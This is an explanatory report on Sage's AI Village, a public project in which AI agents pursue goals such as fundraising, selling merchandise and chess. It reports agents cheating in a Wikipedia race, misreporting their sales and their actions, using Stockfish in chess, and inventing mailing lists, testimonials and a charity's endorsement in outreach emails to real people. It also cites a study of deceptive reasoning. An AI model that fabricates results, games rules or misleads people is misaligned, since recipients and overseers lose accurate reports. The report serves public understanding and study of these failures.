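# Sage's AI Village: frontier AI agents working in public, 2025–2026

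## Why Sage put AI agents on public view, and how the Village works

The AI Village is a public project in which AI agents from competing developers pursue open-ended goals together, and anyone can watch in a web browser. An agent here is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) that software runs in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. Each agent has its own internet-connected computer, and they share a group chat. Sage's staff set a goal, usually for one to four weeks, and mostly let the agents work on their own. Goals have included raising money for charity, selling merchandise and playing an online chess tournament. The project has run on weekdays since the start of April 2025, originally as Agent Village.

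AI Digest, a website of interactive explainers about AI, runs the Village. It is a project of Sage, a small US charity that also makes forecasting tools such as Fatebook, which people use to track their predictions. AI Digest started in October 2023 and had published ten explainers and demos by June 2025, with a staff of three, according to its funding application *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*. Adam Binksmith directs Sage. Zak Miller, a former philosophy professor, built the Village's software, and Shoshannah Tekofsky, who has a doctorate in data science, writes most of the reports on what the agents do. The team's main funder in June 2025 was the foundation Open Philanthropy, which had recommended $550,000 for the explainers and demos in its grant notice *Sage AI explainers*.

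AI Digest justifies this work by arguing that policymakers and the public need to be well informed about AI, and that reading papers "isn't a substitute for exploring actual AI interactions". The first editorial principle in the funding application is to show rather than tell. Most of the site's demos do this for a few minutes with one visitor and one model, while the Village does it for months.

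### From a hundred agents to four

The idea came largely from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes explosive. He proposed it to Sage in August 2024, according to his *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025). His plan was much bigger than what Sage built. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, he wanted to give 100 agents a computer each, let each one follow its own goal in its own way, and stream the whole thing. In *The AI Village*, a June 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Binksmith recalled that Kokotajlo had written the proposal as a month-by-month story in which the agents at some point voted new agents into existence.

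Sage first tried the format with four agents: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and o1 and GPT-4o from OpenAI. They ran for about two hours a day. Binksmith announced the project a week after it began, in *Introducing the AI Village*, and promised to add more capable models as developers released them. Kokotajlo had imagined a hundred separate goals, but these agents shared one, which was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. Viewers therefore mostly saw how the models handled an assigned task alongside one another, rather than what different models chose to do when left alone, as they would have under Kokotajlo's plan. Sage did later let the agents choose their own goals occasionally.

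Answering a sceptic in an online forum, Binksmith said the Village was for tech policy people, "influencers+tastemakers" and staff at AI labs. He said the hope was to ground the response to AI in what the systems can and will be able to do. Sage wanted people to improve their own understanding, he added, and was not making an optimised pitch for AI safety. The funding application describes a slightly different audience. In it, AI Digest aims at educated people already interested in AI and at policy professionals, and expects to reach governments mainly through these groups' opinions. Its long-term ambition was to be a trusted and widely followed source during an "intelligence explosion", the period of very fast progress that *AI 2027* describes, and it would need an audience before then. By February 2026 the emphasis had changed again, and Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village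 in 2025?* described a format that "a broad audience" could understand.

These audiences overlap, but a lab engineer and a casual newspaper reader need different things from the same footage. Sage also had no good way of finding out what either of them took from it. The application acknowledges that AI Digest could not easily measure its effect on policy professionals, and proposes collecting anecdotes of use, weighted by importance. Its hypothetical example is a White House aide who uses an AI Digest chart in a conversation that shifts a senior official's view. Such anecdotes can show that somebody important used the material, but not that viewers came away with an accurate picture, which was the second of AI Digest's editorial principles.

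### What benchmarks leave out

Developers and researchers mostly measure AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Tekofsky argues that these test narrow abilities under controlled conditions. A benchmark can establish whether a model solves a coding problem, but it gives little idea of what the model does with a computer, an internet connection and an instruction such as "raise money for charity". It also gives little idea of how the model handles ambiguous instructions, what it does when it is stuck, whether it makes things up, and what happens when several models have to work together. Binksmith said in the podcast interview that most tasks people give to agents are already fairly specific, whereas a Village agent has to get from "raise money" to "set up a fundraising page" to "choose which fundraising site" by itself. Much of the difficulty of real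 work lies in those steps, which a benchmark author has usually done in advance.

Kokotajlo called the Village a "qualitative benchmark" and compared it to a familiar chart of pictures that successive versions of the image generator Midjourney made from one prompt. The pictures convey the progress much better than a table of scores would. The comparison helps explain the Village, but it makes the Village seem a better measurement than it is. The Midjourney chart holds the prompt fixed, whereas the Village's goals, team and software change, and newer agents inherit a setting that older ones have shaped.

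Tekofsky describes the Village as "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment". An existence proof shows that a behaviour can happen, but not how often it does. One example came from a test village that Sage ran before the public launch, in which four models raced across Wikipedia. Players in this game may move between pages only by clicking links. A Claude model noticed that the address bar contained the name of the current page, typed in the name of the target and went straight there. The o1 model also tried to jump to the end and claim victory. Binksmith, who told the story, noted that nobody had spelled out the rules to the models, although he thought they could have recited them. The race showed that models of early 2025 could take a forbidden shortcut without anybody suggesting it, but a single race can't show how often they would do so.

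Sage accepted this limit on purpose. It keeps one continuous Village with a single shared history and seldom reruns anything, because Binksmith cared more about presenting current abilities accessibly than producing new research. One history is far easier to follow than many repetitions of the same week, but it leaves a sample of one.

### One turn of the loop

A scaffold is the software that gives a model its prompt and tools and carries out its actions. The Village's scaffold began as a modified version of a demonstration Anthropic had released for computer use, in which a model operates ordinary programs by reading screenshots, clicking and typing. Binksmith describes how a turn works in *How the AI Village works* (June 2026).

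The Village's server sends the model a prompt with three parts. Sage's staff wrote the first, which describes the agent's situation, tools and current goal. The second is the agent's memory, a long text that the agent has written itself. The third contains new messages in the group chat, along with the agent's own latest actions and the thoughts that went with them. The model replies in a set format that specifies one tool and how to use it, for instance to click at certain coordinates, type some text or send a message to the chat. The server carries out the action on the agent's computer, takes a screenshot, and sends the model a new prompt that includes it. This repeats until the day's session ends.

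To write an email, an agent looks at a screenshot of the inbox and requests a click at the coordinates where the "compose" button seems to be. If the coordinates are right, the next screenshot shows an empty message. If they are off by a few pixels, it shows the same inbox, and the agent has to work out what went wrong from a still image. Such misses were common in 2025. Claude models located buttons fairly well, but the others were so unreliable that Sage gave them an extra tool that returns the coordinates of whatever they describe.

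An agent can also skip the screen and type commands directly to its Linux operating system. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model that cannot process images, works only that way and sometimes asks other agents to click things for it. Each agent has a Google account for email and documents and an account on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. In the early months Sage kept the Google passwords from the agents because the agents would have leaked them on the live stream. Sage has since also required agents to get staff approval before contacting strangers. Staff set a goal by posting a message in the chat, and by mid-2026 they were adding perhaps one to four steering messages a week.

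Sage keeps the scaffold general so that a programmer's work on it doesn't solve the task for the model. Binksmith gives the example of the harnesses developers have built to help language models play Pokémon, which supply so much information about the game that it is hard to tell how much the model contributes. But a general scaffold could also make the models look less capable than they are. To check, Sage added a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 to the Village on a scaffold derived from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Over four months, the staff noticed no major difference between the two copies. This is somewhat reassuring, though the comparison covered only one model and relied on the staff's impressions rather than scores.

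### Memory, and how a guess becomes a fact

A model can take in only so much text at once, and the Village produces more than that within hours. After every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to use a tool called "consolidate". The agent writes down everything it wants to keep, the server adds this note to the end of its memory, and the agent starts a new session with only that memory as a record of its past. When the memory grows too long, the agent has to rewrite it in a shorter form. Sage rejects absurdly short rewrites, because an agent could otherwise erase most of what it knew in one step. In the first version, an agent could add a line to its memory after each chat message or computer session. Memories carry over from one goal to the next, which makes the Village's agents some of the longest-running anywhere.

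Agents still forget things. Binksmith mentions that an agent will sometimes forget it has a Twitter account and never tweet again. Agents can ask a search tool a question, and a second model answers it from the chat transcripts of the relevant dates. But an agent will only use the tool if it suspects it has forgotten something.

Forgetting is probably a smaller problem for the agents than false certainty. Kozobarich, an outside observer who has also written a guest post for the Village's blog, points out in the essay *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that a summary tends to keep a conclusion and drop the doubts that came with it. During a session the agent can check its action log, but after a few rewrites of its memory only the conclusion is left, and the agent takes it as given. In the summer of 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept misclicking while trying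 to list a product for sale, and it recorded the failures in its memory as interface errors. After that it began each session with a list of apparent bugs and took the next misclick for another one.

Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have behaved the same way. Observers can't tell from the Village, because it runs only one copy of nearly every model. When an agent behaves oddly for weeks, the cause may be the model's general character or a sentence the agent once wrote to itself.

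### What a viewer sees

Visitors to the Village's website can watch the agents' screens live, follow the group chat, and open each agent's memory and a shortened record of its reasoning. In the first months, visitors could also write in the chat. Everything stays available afterwards, so visitors can scroll back to the first day and watch the agents choose their charity. A timeline lists each goal with its dates, when models joined and left, and changes in running hours.

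The timeline also has a paragraph on how each goal went. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote these paragraphs in the November 2025 version, so a visitor who reads only the timeline is relying on one language model's account of what other language models did. AI Digest fairly labels the paragraphs as possibly inaccurate. For example, one gives about 25 attendees for a live event that the agents organised in a San Francisco park, while Sage's own posts give 23. Small errors like that do little harm, and Binksmith has found the automatic summaries rather good at catching mistakes that the agents missed.

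Few people will watch for long, because there are several screens to follow, the agents are slow, and much of what they do is dull. Even the first fundraiser left Tekofsky with 60 hours of footage on each of five channels, so she had software summarise the record and then looked for patterns in the summaries. Binksmith said in the podcast interview that the live site was for people who already wanted the details, and that most others would plausibly hear about the Village through something like a newspaper article about a surprising thing the agents had done. Kokotajlo also expected the stories to reach more people than the site. The project therefore has a blog, the newsletter *AI Village*, which carried twelve posts between late August 2025 and early July 2026, nine of them by Tekofsky.

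The wider public therefore sees the Village through several rounds of selection, which favor surprising incidents over routine ones. Readers of the posts get a fair idea of what the agents are capable of at their best and strangest, but a much poorer idea of how they usually behave. Binksmith wrote in June 2026 that the team could highlight only a fraction of the agents' output and missed much of the rest. By then, more than 15 agents were working four hours a day, and Sage released over a year of their transcripts so that outside researchers could examine them directly.

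## April to July 2025: agents helped by viewers, and a dispute over the project's value

For most of the Village's first three months, anyone watching could type into the chat that the agents used to coordinate. Some viewers solved problems for the agents, others sent them on errands, and the agents tended to go along with both. Their three main goals in this period were to raise money for charity, hold a live event and compete to sell merchandise. They made some progress on all three, though their share of the credit varies considerably.

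### The fundraiser

The agents began on 2 April and had until about 10 May to choose a charity and raise money for it. They picked Helen Keller International, opened a page on the donation site JustGiving and raised $300 within a week, Binksmith reported at the time. They raised $1,984 in total, of which $1,481 went to Helen Keller International and $503 to the Malaria Consortium.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the work. According to Tekofsky, it set up the JustGiving page, ran a Twitter account, sent a press release, hosted a public question session and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective giving. The others contributed much less. GPT-4o kept pausing itself for reasons Sage never worked out. The o1 model commented on Reddit to try to build a reputation, until Reddit suspended it as a bot. Its successor, o3, made images but struggled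 to share them.

Viewers asked the agents for games of Wordle, a four-day itinerary for Warsaw, cat videos and maths tutoring in Spanish. The agents often dropped what they were doing, and Sage had to introduce chat moderation sooner than it had planned. But people also gave the agents corrections they badly needed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to thank donors by email, drafted the message and then made up an address. A human had to tell it that the address wasn't real and that debugging wouldn't help. Sage's staff also had to urge the agents to stop writing progress trackers and do something else.

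The agents were open about being AI, and Sage did not ask donors why they gave, so nobody knows how many gave because they cared about malaria and how many gave for the novelty. Running the agents for a month cost about $3,700, more than they raised in total, although Sage never presented them as an efficient way to raise money.

### A story in Dolores Park

Sage let the agents choose their second goal. They wanted to write an interactive story. Staff hinted that this was a little modest, and the agents combined the story with a suggestion from Twitter to hold an event for 100 people. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, GPT-4.1 wrote all of "Resonance", a science-fiction story with branching choices, within the first hours.

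Finding somewhere to read it took most of the next month. The o3 model led the search with a budget it had made up, and insisted that it had a phone and could make the calls. In 26 days it sent one email to a venue, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 sent seven between them. Sonnet began negotiating with one venue before learning that it cost $7,500. Binksmith finally told the agents to pick a public park instead and concentrate on getting people to come, and o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco.

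Then o3 referred to a 93-person mailing list that did not exist. It told Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. All four agents spent the next four days trying to recover the contents, while viewers repeatedly told them there had never been any. Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its inbox and collected the addresses of the other agents and Sage's helpdesk. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* records that Binksmith eventually told the agents that one of them had probably hallucinated the list "and then you all recorded it to your memory".

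Tekofsky later put the loss at more than eight hours of every agent's time, or the full four days at two hours a day. She blames sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with what they are told. The Village's memory system probably made this worse. Once each agent had written the list down, it could find the list in its own notes and hear about it from the three other agents, so a stranger in the chat had to argue against both. A single agent might also have invented the list, but no other agent would have confirmed it.

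On 18 June, 23 people came to the park. The agents had produced the story, the slides, a sign-up form, a website and the publicity. Viewers had offered to phone a library and reported that the sign-up form was broken. After dozens of dead links, they had also taught the agents to paste web addresses instead of retyping them. Sage provided someone to livestream the event, and Sonnet found the host the agents needed by tweeting the day before.

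She was Larissa Schiavo, who works with Eleos AI Research, a group that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve rights. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, her account of the evening, she describes receiving the slides 22 minutes before she was due and turning up with a laptop and her own satellite internet connection. She read the story aloud and counted the votes at each branch. When one vote led to a passage that made no sense, she asked the agents to fix it, and they edited the slides while the audience waited. She writes that the audience was mostly people she knew, including her fiancé and one of her bosses, and others interested in AI safety. The turnout is therefore weak evidence that the agents could draw a crowd of strangers, though one person claimed to have flown in from Texas.

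Afterwards the agents tried to order Schiavo a cheese pizza but failed because they had no credit card. While they were still trying, a running group from elsewhere in the park walked over and offered its leftover cheese pizzas. This was a coincidence, but a viewer who saw the agents on a delivery site and then saw the pizza could easily have thought they had ordered it.

### T-shirts and a plea for help

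On 26 June Sage told each agent to open an online shop and compete to make the most profit. The agents used print-on-demand services, which make an item only after a customer orders it, so they needed no stock. Binksmith provided his own details for identity checks. On 16 July he reviewed the shops' accounts and announced the results, which appear in AI Digest's *Holiday*.

| Agent | Profit | Revenue | Orders |
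|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | $126 | $564 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $68 | $198 | 8 |
| o3 | $39 | $111 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $22 | $106 | 4 |

Several of the agents were wrong about their own sales. Opus 4 misread its dashboard and greatly overcounted its orders, while o3 counted none. The same mistakes appear in AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, the AI-written summary on the Village's timeline, which lists 40 orders for Opus 4, no sales for o3 and no products for Gemini. The summary names the right winner but gets little else right, and the model that wrote it seems to have relied on the agents' own claims.

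Viewers were heavily involved in the first few days. They solved CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep bots out) for the two Claude models. Opus 4 spent over 75 minutes on a "Create store" button that would not work, until a viewer noticed that its shop's name was too long. Other viewers invented market news, including a boom in squirrel merchandise and a presidential subsidy for Japanese bears. Gemini immediately dropped its plan for a picture of a neural network blooming like a flower and designed a bear T-shirt instead.

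Opus 4 won largely by publishing promotional articles. It posted more than 25 on Telegraph, which let it post without verifying an email address, and some advertised a "mystery discount" of 38.5%. In one of its more useful contributions, o3 went through the checkout, found no such discount and published an article saying so. Binksmith recalls in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* that o3 opened no shop for the first few days and gave the other agents technical support, much of it hallucinated, until Sage reminded it of the goal.

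Gemini's trouble was the misclicking described earlier. On 9 July it published an article called "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI". Gemini's later account of the contest for Sage's blog, *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, lists an unresponsive "Publish" button, an inaccessible folder, a broken terminal and a broken browser. Sage explains in notes on the post that there had been one real fault, in the terminal, but most of the "bugs" were Gemini's own errors. Gemini had also emailed the helpdesk before publishing its plea and ignored the answer. Miller and Schiavo intervened the day after the plea, and Miller traced the problem to misplaced clicks.

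People remember the plea because it reads like distress. Tekofsky, in *The AI Village in Numbers*, counted emotional words in the agents' messages and found that Gemini's negative wording peaked around 15 July, as the contest ended. But over its whole time in the Village, Gemini scored barely higher than o3. Word counts can't show whether Gemini felt anything. There is better evidence for the misdiagnosis, because staff could compare Gemini's complaints with its screen. They later told it to assume operator error by default. This helped until Gemini had rewritten its memory so often that the instruction lost its meaning.

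### Closing the chat

During the contest, Sage made the chat agent-only to see what strategies the agents would adopt, and how well they would carry them out, without human advice. By then it was hard to tell the agents' own strategies from those suggested by viewers. One viewer had suggested that Opus 4 play a "dark overlord", and it did so for days until Binksmith asked it to stop.

Sage has given two dates for closing the chat to viewers. Tekofsky's review of the year dates it to midway through the merchandise contest, whereas Sage's AI Village newsletter describes viewers posting in the chat from April to August. These can both be right, because Sage most likely closed the chat from July while the agents worked on goals, reopened it for at least one holiday, and shut viewers out for good in August. Viewers were still helping on 30 June, so the first closure came after that, probably in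 the first days of July. On 16 July, Binksmith told the agents that the chat was open again for their holiday. The AI Digest timeline also records a human finding the agents a working link during another holiday in mid-August, though this may have been a member of staff.

After the chat closed, viewers could no longer advise the agents but could still buy from them. When it reopened in July, users immediately pointed out that most of the T-shirts came in a single size, and one of them had bought an extra-small that did not fit. Tekofsky describes what the agents did while the chat was closed, including the merchandise sales, as "almost fully autonomous", though she notes that viewers were often the customers. That description is generous for the T-shirts, because viewers had also helped to open the shops.

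The closure also left the agents with less help. A viewer had spotted what was wrong with Opus 4's shop in an afternoon, whereas Gemini misdiagnosed its own problems for days before anyone stepped in. Sage argues in the newsletter that the early agents were so bad at using computers that they needed close help to make progress. That seems right, so the results of April to June are best read as what these models could do with help from viewers.

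### Kokotajlo asks for $4 million a year

Shortly after the park event, Kokotajlo published *My pitch for the AI Village*, in which he guessed that the AI safety community should spend about $4 million a year on the project. He gave $100,000 himself and acknowledged that he was biased towards his own idea.

He argued that the Village was useful for both science and public understanding. It would be the "qualitative benchmark" that he compared to the Midjourney pictures. Its agents can also recruit humans, which few tests allow, and Kokotajlo thought this freedom might reveal things nobody was looking for, such as one developer's models growing more manipulative than another's over long periods. He also thought it plausible that the Village would go viral repeatedly and so teach the public what was happening in AI. People who had found the subject abstract would see agents pursuing goals and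 start to take it seriously. Tekofsky had told him that this was the main reaction among people with no previous interest in AI.

According to AI Digest's funding application, by early June its Twitter following had grown from about 800 to 3,800 in two and a half months, TechCrunch had covered the Village, and a YouTube video featuring it had 48,000 views. This was a good start, but far short of the million fans in the fictional 2027 that Kokotajlo attached to his pitch.

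He was also asking for more than Sage, whose most ambitious budget for all of AI Digest was $2.3 million a year, plus $500,000 to run the Village around the clock. Kokotajlo expected his gift to increase the agents' running time from two hours a day to about eight. It rose to three hours in July and four in October, though by then there were more agents.

Other money came in smaller amounts. Open Philanthropy's grant had covered the previous year, the Foresight Institute expected to give $100,000 for the Village, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had advanced $20,000. On Manifund, a site where selected "regrantors" have budgets to give away, four regrantors gave AI Digest a total of $97,000. Joel Becker recommended $71,700 of this because of what the Village might become. He called it one of the most interesting science projects in AI and thought that funders, and perhaps Sage itself,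 were wrong to treat it mainly as communications. He also wrote that it was unclear what anyone should learn from it yet, because he didn't know how far to trust the set-up and "the effective sample size is tiny".

### The objections

Some readers of the pitch thought the price was too high. Kokotajlo had estimated that the community spent around $100 million a year, and one commenter replied that 4% of alignment spending was clearly too much for the project. Kokotajlo didn't defend the figure strongly. He said he would probably move his own donations elsewhere once the Village had $400,000 a year for computing.

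He had raised the problem of hype himself, and answered that AI companies already had plenty of it, so the Village would add little. This answers most of the concern about harm, but it also weakens the case for the benefit, as a commenter who advises the campaign group ControlAI pointed out. The commenter argued that people could already watch ChatGPT improve, that the companies were working hard at flashy demonstrations, and that anyone who wanted a pause in AI development could fund campaigning directly. Kokotajlo replied that he expected to learn about as much from the Village over the next few years as from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. That is a good reason to fund research, but it doesn't show that the public needed another demonstration.

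Kokotajlo took more seriously the worry that the Village would help developers find and fix their agents' weaknesses, which he called the main way the project could do net harm. He answered that the same is true of any serious evaluator's work, asked whether he should be suppressing information about what AI can do, and said he still hoped people outside the companies would wake up in time. A critic replied that sharing information is different from building a test that companies can run repeatedly to improve their scores. Kokotajlo's answer doesn't address this distinction, but the objection largely doesn't apply to the Village as it was designed in 2025. It would have made a poor training target because it had one continuous history, no fixed score and hardly any reruns. The critic was unsure that the existing Village had the problem and worried more about the scaled-up versions in the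 pitch, to which the objection still applies.

A commenter named Simeon wanted Sage to choose "less cute goals" and to highlight cheating and other dark tendencies. Sage replied that it had reported the cheating in the Wikipedia race, and that o3 had recently claimed to have won a leadership election without checking the results. But the agents had mostly been cooperative and clumsy, so Sage mostly reported that. Simeon answered that raising money for charity is an unusually benevolent goal, and suggested making as much money as possible. Sage liked the idea but was wary of giving the agents bank accounts, because Gemini had tweeted its own Twitter password the day before. The merchandise contest partly met Simeon's request, but selling T-shirts gives agents few chances to show dark tendencies.

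Months later, a commenter who had followed the Village made the same complaint, calling it "just too lovable". The commenter wrote that viewers end up rooting for the agents and conclude that AI agents are mostly harmless. Kokotajlo replied that he had never meant the Village as a scary demonstration, and that if it made people expect slower progress, perhaps they were right to. But he added that he was quite worried that the Village understated AI's abilities, because its software might not suit the models and the agents kept getting in one another's way. If it does, viewers are reassured partly because of the set-up, and the Village is not a good reason to expect slower progress.

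Another commenter complained that people from the AI safety world were helping the agents too much. The agents had asked to hold their event at Lighthaven, a venue with ties to that world, and Lighthaven had declined, largely because hosting it there would have felt fake. Binksmith mostly agreed with the commenter and pointed to the experiment with closing the chat. He added that an agent that decided on its own to approach sympathetic people would be showing useful strategic sense. Closing the chat does address the problem of advice, since agents without viewers there have to think of Lighthaven on their own. But it doesn't change who attends, and Schiavo's description of the audience in the park supports the commenter's complaint.

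The last worry was that people who come across one clumsy episode will decide that agents are rubbish, or even a dead end, because most people don't follow AI closely enough to notice how fast it improves. The same commenter expected companies to put on their own demonstrations once agents were good, which would leave the Village with little to add. Kokotajlo answered only the second point, saying he hoped the agents would by then be doing things no company would advertise, such as making difficult ethical decisions or trying to work out their own values. His Midjourney comparison comes closest to answering the first, but it doesn't help much. That chart shows progress by putting all the versions on one page, and somebody who reads a single article about Gemini's T-shirts sees agents at only one stage.

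## August to December 2025: agents working alone, false claims and unwanted email

Sage had first closed the chat to viewers during the merchandise contest, and in the goals that followed the agents could consult only one another and Sage's staff. The Village grew from seven agents running three hours a day to about ten running four hours a day. In late summer the agents played browser games and debated AI policy, and at the end of September they began a week of giving each other "therapy" for recurring problems. From September their goals increasingly involved strangers, starting with research participants and later including charities, journalists and blog readers. Staff caught some false promises before they reached anyone, but the agents sent most of their emails without human review.

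### An experiment without its conditions

On 8 September Sage asked the agents to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. The agents decided to study how much people trust an AI's recommendations, and how the AI's personality affects that trust. Claude Opus 4.1 planned 18 conditions, each with five scenarios, and calculated that it needed 126 participants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added nonexistent rooms, time slots and human experimenters to the plan.

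Staff intervened because the agents were about to promise participants money, confidentiality and ethics approval. The agents could provide none of these, and everything in the Village is public. Tekofsky says in *Research Robots* that staff suggested a design without such promises and reminded the agents that they could recruit through Twitter and email. Reddit, Discord and LinkedIn had blocked them. Sonnet made up most of the addresses for its email campaign, then posted on Twitter. The study had 39 participants.

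When Opus 4.1 exported the results, it found that nobody had been assigned to any of the 18 conditions. According to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, the survey asked people for the last digit of their birth year to assign them at random, but Opus never built the step that used the answer. Without groups to compare, the agents could not have learned what makes people trust an AI, even with a full 126 responses.

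Tekofsky concluded that the agents could design a good experiment but could carry out only a bad one. She also credited much of the recruitment to the staff's suggestions, so she was too generous here as well when she later described the agents' work without viewers as almost fully autonomous.

### Poverty, blogs and chess

The next big goal, set on 20 October, was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. Opus 4.1 built a working website where people in six countries could check which benefits they might qualify for. Reddit blocked the agents' attempts to advertise it, so they emailed charities instead. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) describes how the agents spent the last day trying to add two missing spaces to a settings file, which they lacked the credentials to save. By then nobody was known to have used the website.

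In November each agent had to start a blog on Substack and find an audience. Several instead helped o3 repair software left over from the poverty goal. They spent nine days on it, partly because o3 had been editing a copy of a file in the wrong folder, so its corrections never reached the real project. Claude Opus 4.5 joined on 25 November. An outside observer's post, *The Best Lack All Conviction*, describes it as more focused on blogging and conscientious about answering readers. Opus 4.5 gained 98 subscribers in a week, the most of any agent, though the agents' readers were often the Village's own viewers. AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025) records that some readers grew fond of the agents, and that one wrote a memorial poem for o3 and Opus 4.1, which were about to leave.

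Agents could also help each other. During the August games contest, they announced which games they were beating, and others copied their choices and scored better. Sage reran the contest without the shared chat, one of its few such tests, and Tekofsky reports that the agents then stuck with whichever game they found first.

December's chess tournament was on the free website Lichess. Binksmith solved the site's CAPTCHAs for the agents, but GPT-5 still failed to log in all week. Opus 4.5 tried to make a move by clicking and failed for 28 consecutive sessions. It then followed a human's suggestion to send its moves as typed commands, and finished with 91 moves, according to AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament*. Gemini 3 Pro apparently came to believe that a person was operating its computer.

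DeepSeek-V3.2 finished with three wins and one loss. But Sage found that the only checkmates in the tournament came from agents using Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, to choose their moves. Other games ended on time or by resignation, including one that Opus 4.5 resigned because Gemini 2.5 Pro asked it to. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counted using Stockfish as cheating. The rules were rather unclear, because Lichess forbids computer assistance but Binksmith had told the agents that this didn't matter as long as they played only one another.

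### How much better were the newer models?

Tekofsky also cites the tournament as evidence of progress. Opus 4.5 played 15 matches, while 3.7 Sonnet played 8. When the agents built an online museum about their year, Opus made 18 exhibits and Sonnet made 8. She concludes that the newer model worked at nearly double the pace.

Both agents had the same goal at the same time, so this comparison is fairer than one between a spring fundraiser and a winter blog. But it measures only how much they did, not how well. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces Binksmith's list of results, in which Opus 4.5 has three losses and no wins, and Sonnet has no finished games. Most of the "matches" were therefore started but never finished. Tekofsky gives no measure of the exhibits' quality.

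Her other comparisons concern how agents failed. The o3 model had made up a phone and a budget and kept abandoning its goals to work on spreadsheets, while GPT-5.2 had done neither by February 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro expressed despair when things went wrong, whereas Gemini 3 Pro kept going. These differences fit the impression of rapid improvement better than the match counts do, although GPT-5.2 had been running for much less time than o3 and so had fewer chances to fail.

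### How a refusal became an endorsement

In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky checked the charity emails for false claims, along with emails the agents sent in November to promote a daily puzzle game. Four Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks. Most contained falsehoods, and most went to addresses the agents had invented, so only a few dozen reached a person. Tekofsky compared what the agents wrote with what had happened, then looked through their recorded reasoning and memories for an explanation of the falsehoods.

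The best-documented falsehood began when the charity Heifer International politely declined to use the benefits website. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the refusal "shows they read and reviewed our tool". It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had "validated" the website, and that they could use this as social proof. In later emails, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that a senior director had tested the website, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted it, and 3.7 Sonnet added praise for its potential in addiction recovery. Eventually Opus 4.1 told people that Heifer was "deploying globally".

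Opus 4.1 should have known that Sonnet 4.5's claim was false, because Heifer had sent it a separate refusal, which it had understood correctly. Its memory contained both the claim and the refusal, and the scaffold included both in every prompt. Tekofsky found no sign in its reasoning that it meant to deceive anyone. She thinks the most obvious explanation is "doublethink", meaning the model held two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

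This resembles the invented mailing list, which also spread through the chat and the agents' notes. But the agents didn't need a false rumour to start from. Most of them described the puzzle game accurately at first and began making things up after five to ten emails. Opus wrote that many teachers used the game as a warm-up, and 3.7 Sonnet invented testimonials from the teachers. It also invented user numbers, and its recorded reasoning contained only a note about including growth figures "to demonstrate relevance". The agents seem to have invented satisfied users because promotional emails usually mention them.

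This evidence does not support ranking the developers' models by honesty. GPT-5 sent seven emails and made similar false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, all truthful, and Tekofsky tentatively called it the most honest agent in the Village. But the Claude agents began to make false claims at about seven emails, so Gemini may have stopped before it did the same.

The o3 model sent no outreach emails, but it had a habit of making up plausible placeholders for information it couldn't find and later treating them as real. Tekofsky suspected that o3 forgot which details were invented when it shortened its memory. Sage compared it with the other models in the Village and found that o3 did this a lot, while none of the others had the habit. o3 invented details even with a fresh memory. It made up a username and password when asked to create a Twitter account, and a person called Alex Doe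 when asked to build a personal website.

Some of the false claims also reached the AI-written summaries on the Village's AI Digest timeline. The summary of the poverty goal includes the claim that Heifer "had at least reviewed the screener", an inference Tekofsky rejects. The timeline also lists Opus 4.1 as the likely winner of the games contest for finishing a game of Mahjongg, though Tekofsky says it never matched a piece. The summary of the chess tournament describes DeepSeek's program as a "real achievement" and doesn't mention Stockfish.

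### Sixty-four cases in 109,000

Tekofsky wrote in November that Sage had not noticed any "smoking gun", meaning an agent that stated in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then lied. Sage then reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' chain-of-thought reasoning. It found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate information and then did so, for example by reporting fake web addresses or actions it had never taken.

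Sixty-four out of 109,000 records is about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. The rate of deception in messages to people could be far higher, because agents produce these records throughout their work, and much of that work is clicking on things and reading screens, with nobody to mislead. The count also leaves out every falsehood without a stated intention, including the Heifer claims and apparently most of the false statements in the 300 emails.

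The count is uncertain even as a measure of intentional deception. A summary can omit an intention that the full reasoning contained, and the reasoning itself may be incomplete. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2025) placed hints in questions and checked whether models mentioned them when explaining their answers. Over more than 9,000 test cases, the models systematically underreported what had influenced them. Sage could also have overcounted if it mistook a plan to use sample data for a plan to deceive. Tekofsky doesn't explain how Sage searched the summaries or what it counted as intent, so outsiders can't judge either kind of error from her account.

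Calculating a rate of deception requires a known number of opportunities to deceive. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an experiment that created these opportunities by giving 11 agents broken tools or asking them to download files that were not available. An honest agent would have reported the problem. All 11 showed deceptive behaviour, often by guessing or simulating a result and presenting it with confidence, and some fabricated the missing file. The experiment is better evidence than the Village of how agents behave when a task is impossible. The Village shows that agents also embellish when a task is possible, and that they make these embellished claims to real charities.

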